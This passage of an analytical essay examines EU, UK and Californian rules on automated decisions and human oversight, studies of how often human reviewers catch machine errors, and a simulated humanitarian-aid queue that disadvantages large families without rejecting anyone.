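Lawmakers have meanwhile moved towards allowing more automation. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of permitted cases. The proposal would also clarify that automation can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. A firm's automated screening would then not count as unnecessary merely because a recruiter could have read the applications. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most serious automated decisions that do not use sensitive data, provided that people can obtain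 human intervention afterwards. People therefore have to request human review, and an applicant who does not suspect a mistake has little reason to do so.

### Whether a machine is safe

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, design it so that it does not endanger people, and document how they have done so. It contains no general right to a human decision, so a robot may choose its own movements thousands of times an hour without anyone approving them.

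The regulation treats learning as a special concern mainly where safety depends on it. If a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function, such as detecting a hand near a blade, an independent body must assess it before sale. This requirement does not apply if a robot learns only how to polish and a conventional light barrier stops it when someone approaches. The regulation thus favours separating the controller from the safety system, as Yokogawa and JSR did at their chemical plant.

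The regulation also forbids a self-evolving control system to make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. These rules suit technical decisions, because engineers can measure a movement space and test whether the machine stays within it. They do not protect a worker whom the machine treats unfairly without injuring her. For example, a robot that always sends the heaviest boxes to the newest employee may comply with all of these rules if the boxes are light enough to lift safely.

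### Software that hires and dismisses

The EU's AI Act classifies software as high-risk if it is meant to select job applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, monitor and evaluate workers, or assign tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits. A program that assigns jobs purely by qualification and availability may therefore fall outside this category, but one that gives the night shift to whoever clears machine jams fastest is probably high-risk.

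The provider, which develops the system, must manage the system's risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, in this case the employer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and inform workers and their representatives before using the system. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. These rules do not prohibit a firm from using software to dismiss people, but Article 22 of the GDPR may.

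Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, is unusual in naming a psychological problem. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 makes only the provider responsible for this. Yet the employer decides how long a reviewer has for each case and whether she gets into trouble for disagreeing with the software, and a warning on the screen will achieve little if she has only two minutes.

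These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus postponed them. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July and that the deferral includes AI used in employment. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Gornitzky's *EU AI Omnibus Enters into Force* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that without the delay, firms would have had to show compliance before the technical standards were finished. Until the duties apply, a dismissed packer has to rely on the GDPR and national employment law. Some of the AI Act's prohibitions already apply, including one on software that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

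The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) is stricter, but it protects only people who work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons, and if the worker asks for a review, it has two weeks to reply. It must also protect the people who oversee its software from dismissal or other penalties for overriding the software's decisions.

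In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* that California's governor had approved a ban on firing decisions made by AI alone. He had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, objecting that it would have required notices even for innocuous tools. The ban raises the same difficulty as "solely" in the GDPR. A supervisor who spends ten seconds on each of 60 dismissals gives the workers very little protection, even though the software has not acted entirely alone.

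### Approval and supervision

Human review can take place before or during a machine's work. Wood and Rebera distinguish systems with a human "in the loop", which need a person's approval to proceed, from systems with a human "on the loop", which proceed on their own while a person watches and can intervene. The difference matters most when the person does nothing. Suppose a program recommends dismissing a packer and her manager forgets to respond. She keeps her job if the dismissal needs the manager's approval, but loses it if the dismissal takes effect after 48 hours unless the manager objects.

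For a reactor that is heating up, the opposite arrangement is safer. A controller that had to wait for approval before closing the steam valve could cause an accident while the operator was on the telephone. Supervision is better there, provided that

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop the machine < time until the harm

An operator who needs 60 seconds to notice a problem, 30 to understand it and 10 to close a valve can supervise a process that takes five minutes to become dangerous, but not one that takes 90 seconds. Wood and Rebera cite high-frequency trading as a case where no human is fast enough. They also point out that a person in either role may not understand the system well enough to intervene sensibly.

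The AI Act leaves the choice between approval and supervision largely open. Overseers must be able to disregard or override a system's output and to interrupt the system. The Act requires confirmation, normally by two people, only before anyone acts on a match from certain systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. An employer could therefore comply with Article 14 by having someone supervise hundreds of decisions that take effect automatically.

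Firms that use AI agents still tend to keep people closely involved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Nearly three-quarters relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Whether this makes the systems safe depends on how many of their errors people notice.

### How many errors reviewers catch

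*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The combination usually outperformed both when people were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, so most of the systems are now obsolete, but the pattern has a simple explanation that does not depend on the technology.

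Suppose a program decides 1,000 cases and gets 20 of them wrong. A reviewer catches 30% of the errors, which corrects 6 cases. But if she also mistakenly overturns 1% of the 980 correct decisions, she adds about 10 new errors, and the total rises from 20 to 24. In general, review makes the decisions more accurate only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f

where e is the program's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. For a reviewer who corrects 30% of errors, the limits are:

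| Program's error rate | Highest share of correct decisions she may overturn |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 7.5% |
| 40% | 20% |

As programs improve, reviewers have to be more careful to be of any use, although they also meet fewer errors to keep them alert.

A correction rate of 30% is realistic for at least one task. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors who reviewed the drafts caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and they missed false statements about as often as omissions. They were qualified in the field and had to approve each message before it was sent, so the arrangement would have satisfied most laws that require a human in the loop.

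A machine's wrong suggestion can make a reviewer's decisions worse than they would be if she worked alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's incorrect answer. It also describes an experiment in which a risk score did not improve people's decisions and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them because people anchored on the score.

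Review can also work well. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) concerns debt claims where a court may rule for the creditor without a hearing because the defendant never responded. Reviewers checked whether the creditor's documents met each legal requirement, such as showing the correct balance. With an AI assistant that supplied citations, their average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, or 6%, which implies an increase from about 88% to 94%. They also took over 25% less time and made 62% fewer errors when checking the balance.

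The doctors only had to press "send" on a finished message, while the reviewers of debt claims had specific questions to answer and evidence to check. The reviewers also had a clearer standard, since a balance either matches the documents or does not. The debt study is therefore good evidence that AI can help people check facts, but it did not test whether they would notice that a machine's decision was unfair to someone.

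Reviewers can correct only the cases they receive. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes this point about public services, where a system may send its uncertain outputs to staff and release the rest, though the study did not observe any reviewers. How a system selects cases for review can greatly change the workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's tasks but only 29.6% of the other's. The system that needed fewer reviews probably flagged its doubtful answers more accurately.

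Planners often assume that reviewers will perform well. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a program that flags possible errors in food assistance payments in the United States. Its main calculation assumes that the AI finds 80% of detectable errors and that staff correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. If staff correct only 60% of flagged errors, the combined figure falls to 48%, and 17 jurisdictions reach the target by reviewing flagged cases alone. If staff correct all of them, 21 do. When staff also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 24 jurisdictions reach the target at the 60% correction rate and 27 at the 100% rate. In this simulation, adding ordinary reviews therefore helps more than raising the correction rate from 60% to 100%, because ordinary reviews can find errors that the AI missed. If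 the doctors' result applied here and staff corrected 30% of flagged errors, the combined figure would be 24%.

### Testing the reviewers

Employers can test how well their own reviewers perform. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, which an auditor can complete quickly, with experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist can establish that a reviewer has been trained and has a button for rejecting the software's proposal, but not that she would use it.

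A firm could mix 50 invented dismissals with obvious faults into the real cases and ensure that none takes effect. If the reviewer stops 15 of them, her correction rate is about 30%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 17% and 43%. Most firms would learn something from such a test, because there is little evidence from real workplaces. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most studies are either conceptual or use artificial tasks, and researchers are only beginning to observe how people oversee AI in their jobs.

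If reviewers do badly, the firm can change their working conditions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding the system should also not harm their careers, as it might if their employer judges them by cases per hour. The same work describes two tests of meaningful control. First, the system must respond to people's reasons, so the packer keeps her job if the reviewer learns that her scanner was broken. Second, the outcome must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it.

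In many offices, clerks must give reasons only when they depart from the software's recommendation. The German Ethics Council suggests examining the reverse, which would require clerks to justify following it. Justifying 1,000 decisions at five minutes each would take about 83 hours. Clerks might start pasting in standard phrases, but agreeing with the software would at least no longer be the easiest option.

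Replacing the human reviewer with another AI does not reliably solve the problem. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that language models checking clinical notes were much worse at noticing missing information than at noticing false statements, and five types of remedy did not make them good enough at it. In the packer's case, an AI reviewer might not notice that nobody asked her for an explanation.

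### A queue that rejects nobody

The formula for review counts all errors equally, but a wrongful dismissal is usually worse than a wrongful reprieve. If it is ten times as bad, a reviewer who corrects 30% of a good program's wrongful dismissals does more good than harm as long as she overturns fewer than ten correct dismissals for each wrongful one. This is a reason to require human review only for decisions that go against someone.

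In *AllotNet*, Nowak (2026) proposes that an automated system for humanitarian aid may queue cases for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. Nowak cites the record of automated welfare in support, including Australia's Robodebt scheme, which demanded repayments based on averaging people's annual income evenly across fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing and rightly claimed benefits.

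Factories have long given safety devices a similar one-sided authority. A light barrier may stop a press by itself, but resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine. An unnecessary stop loses some production, while a wrong restart could take off a worker's hand. For an aid applicant the risks are reversed, since wrongly refusing help can do more damage than wrongly giving it.

Requiring officials to review every rejection takes staff time. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit. The program approves 6,000 and would reject 4,000, of whom 400 are entitled to it. Reviewing all 4,000 for 15 minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or €40,000 at €40 an hour. If officials catch 30% of the wrongful rejections, 120 more people would get the benefit, at a cost of €333 each. If they catch 80%, 320 more people would get it, at €125 each. Either cost may be well worth paying for a benefit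 of several thousand euros. But at the 30% rate, officials would still approve the rejection of 280 entitled people.

The rule has a deeper problem when money is short, because helping one person leaves less for others. Nowak tested a planning program on 400,000 invented households with a budget of $12 million. Of the 272,508 that could not afford their basic needs, the program funded 109,650. It rejected nobody, but it left the other 162,858 out of the plan. Reviewing each of them for ten minutes would take about 27,000 hours and, at $15 an hour, cost roughly $407,000, enough to pay for about 3,700 average plans in the simulation. If reviewers added a household to the plan, they would also have to take the money from others.

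The order of the queue therefore matters as much as the power to reject. Nowak's program first scored how strong each household's claim was, but then ranked possible aid packages by how much need they would relieve per dollar. Three of the households show the result:

| Household | Rank by strength of claim | Share of basic needs it cannot afford | Monthly cost of basic needs | Cost of its aid package |
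|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 82% | $78.50 | $125 |
| B | 281 | 97% | $271.97 | not funded |
| C | 221,544 | 6% | $106.13 | $40 |

Household B was worse off than A but much more expensive to help. Household C hardly needed help, but a small payment closed its whole gap. The program funded only 384 of the 1,000 households with the strongest claims. Basic needs typically cost 55% more for the households it passed over than for those it funded, mostly because the households passed over were larger. Helping eight people costs more than helping two, but the program's objective function gave the same credit for closing a given share of the gap in either case. As a result, large families tended to wait, although nobody had decided that they should.

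These figures come from a simulation by the program's designer, so they are not evidence of how the system would treat real families, but they do show that a program can disadvantage a group without rejecting any of its members. Nowak recommends an explicit fairness constraint if an aid organisation finds this unacceptable, and wants reviewers to know that the queue does not rank households by need. Reviewers could also examine a random sample of unfunded households. If 200 out of 1,000 deserved priority over those in the plan, the organisation would know it had to change the formula, which would help far more people than correcting the 200 cases by hand.

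Nowak thinks a system that only builds a queue is the kind of arrangement that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the AI Act envisage. The SCHUFA ruling makes this less certain. If aid workers nearly always fund the households at the top and run out of money before reaching the rest, they draw strongly on the ranking, and a court could treat the ranking itself as the decision.
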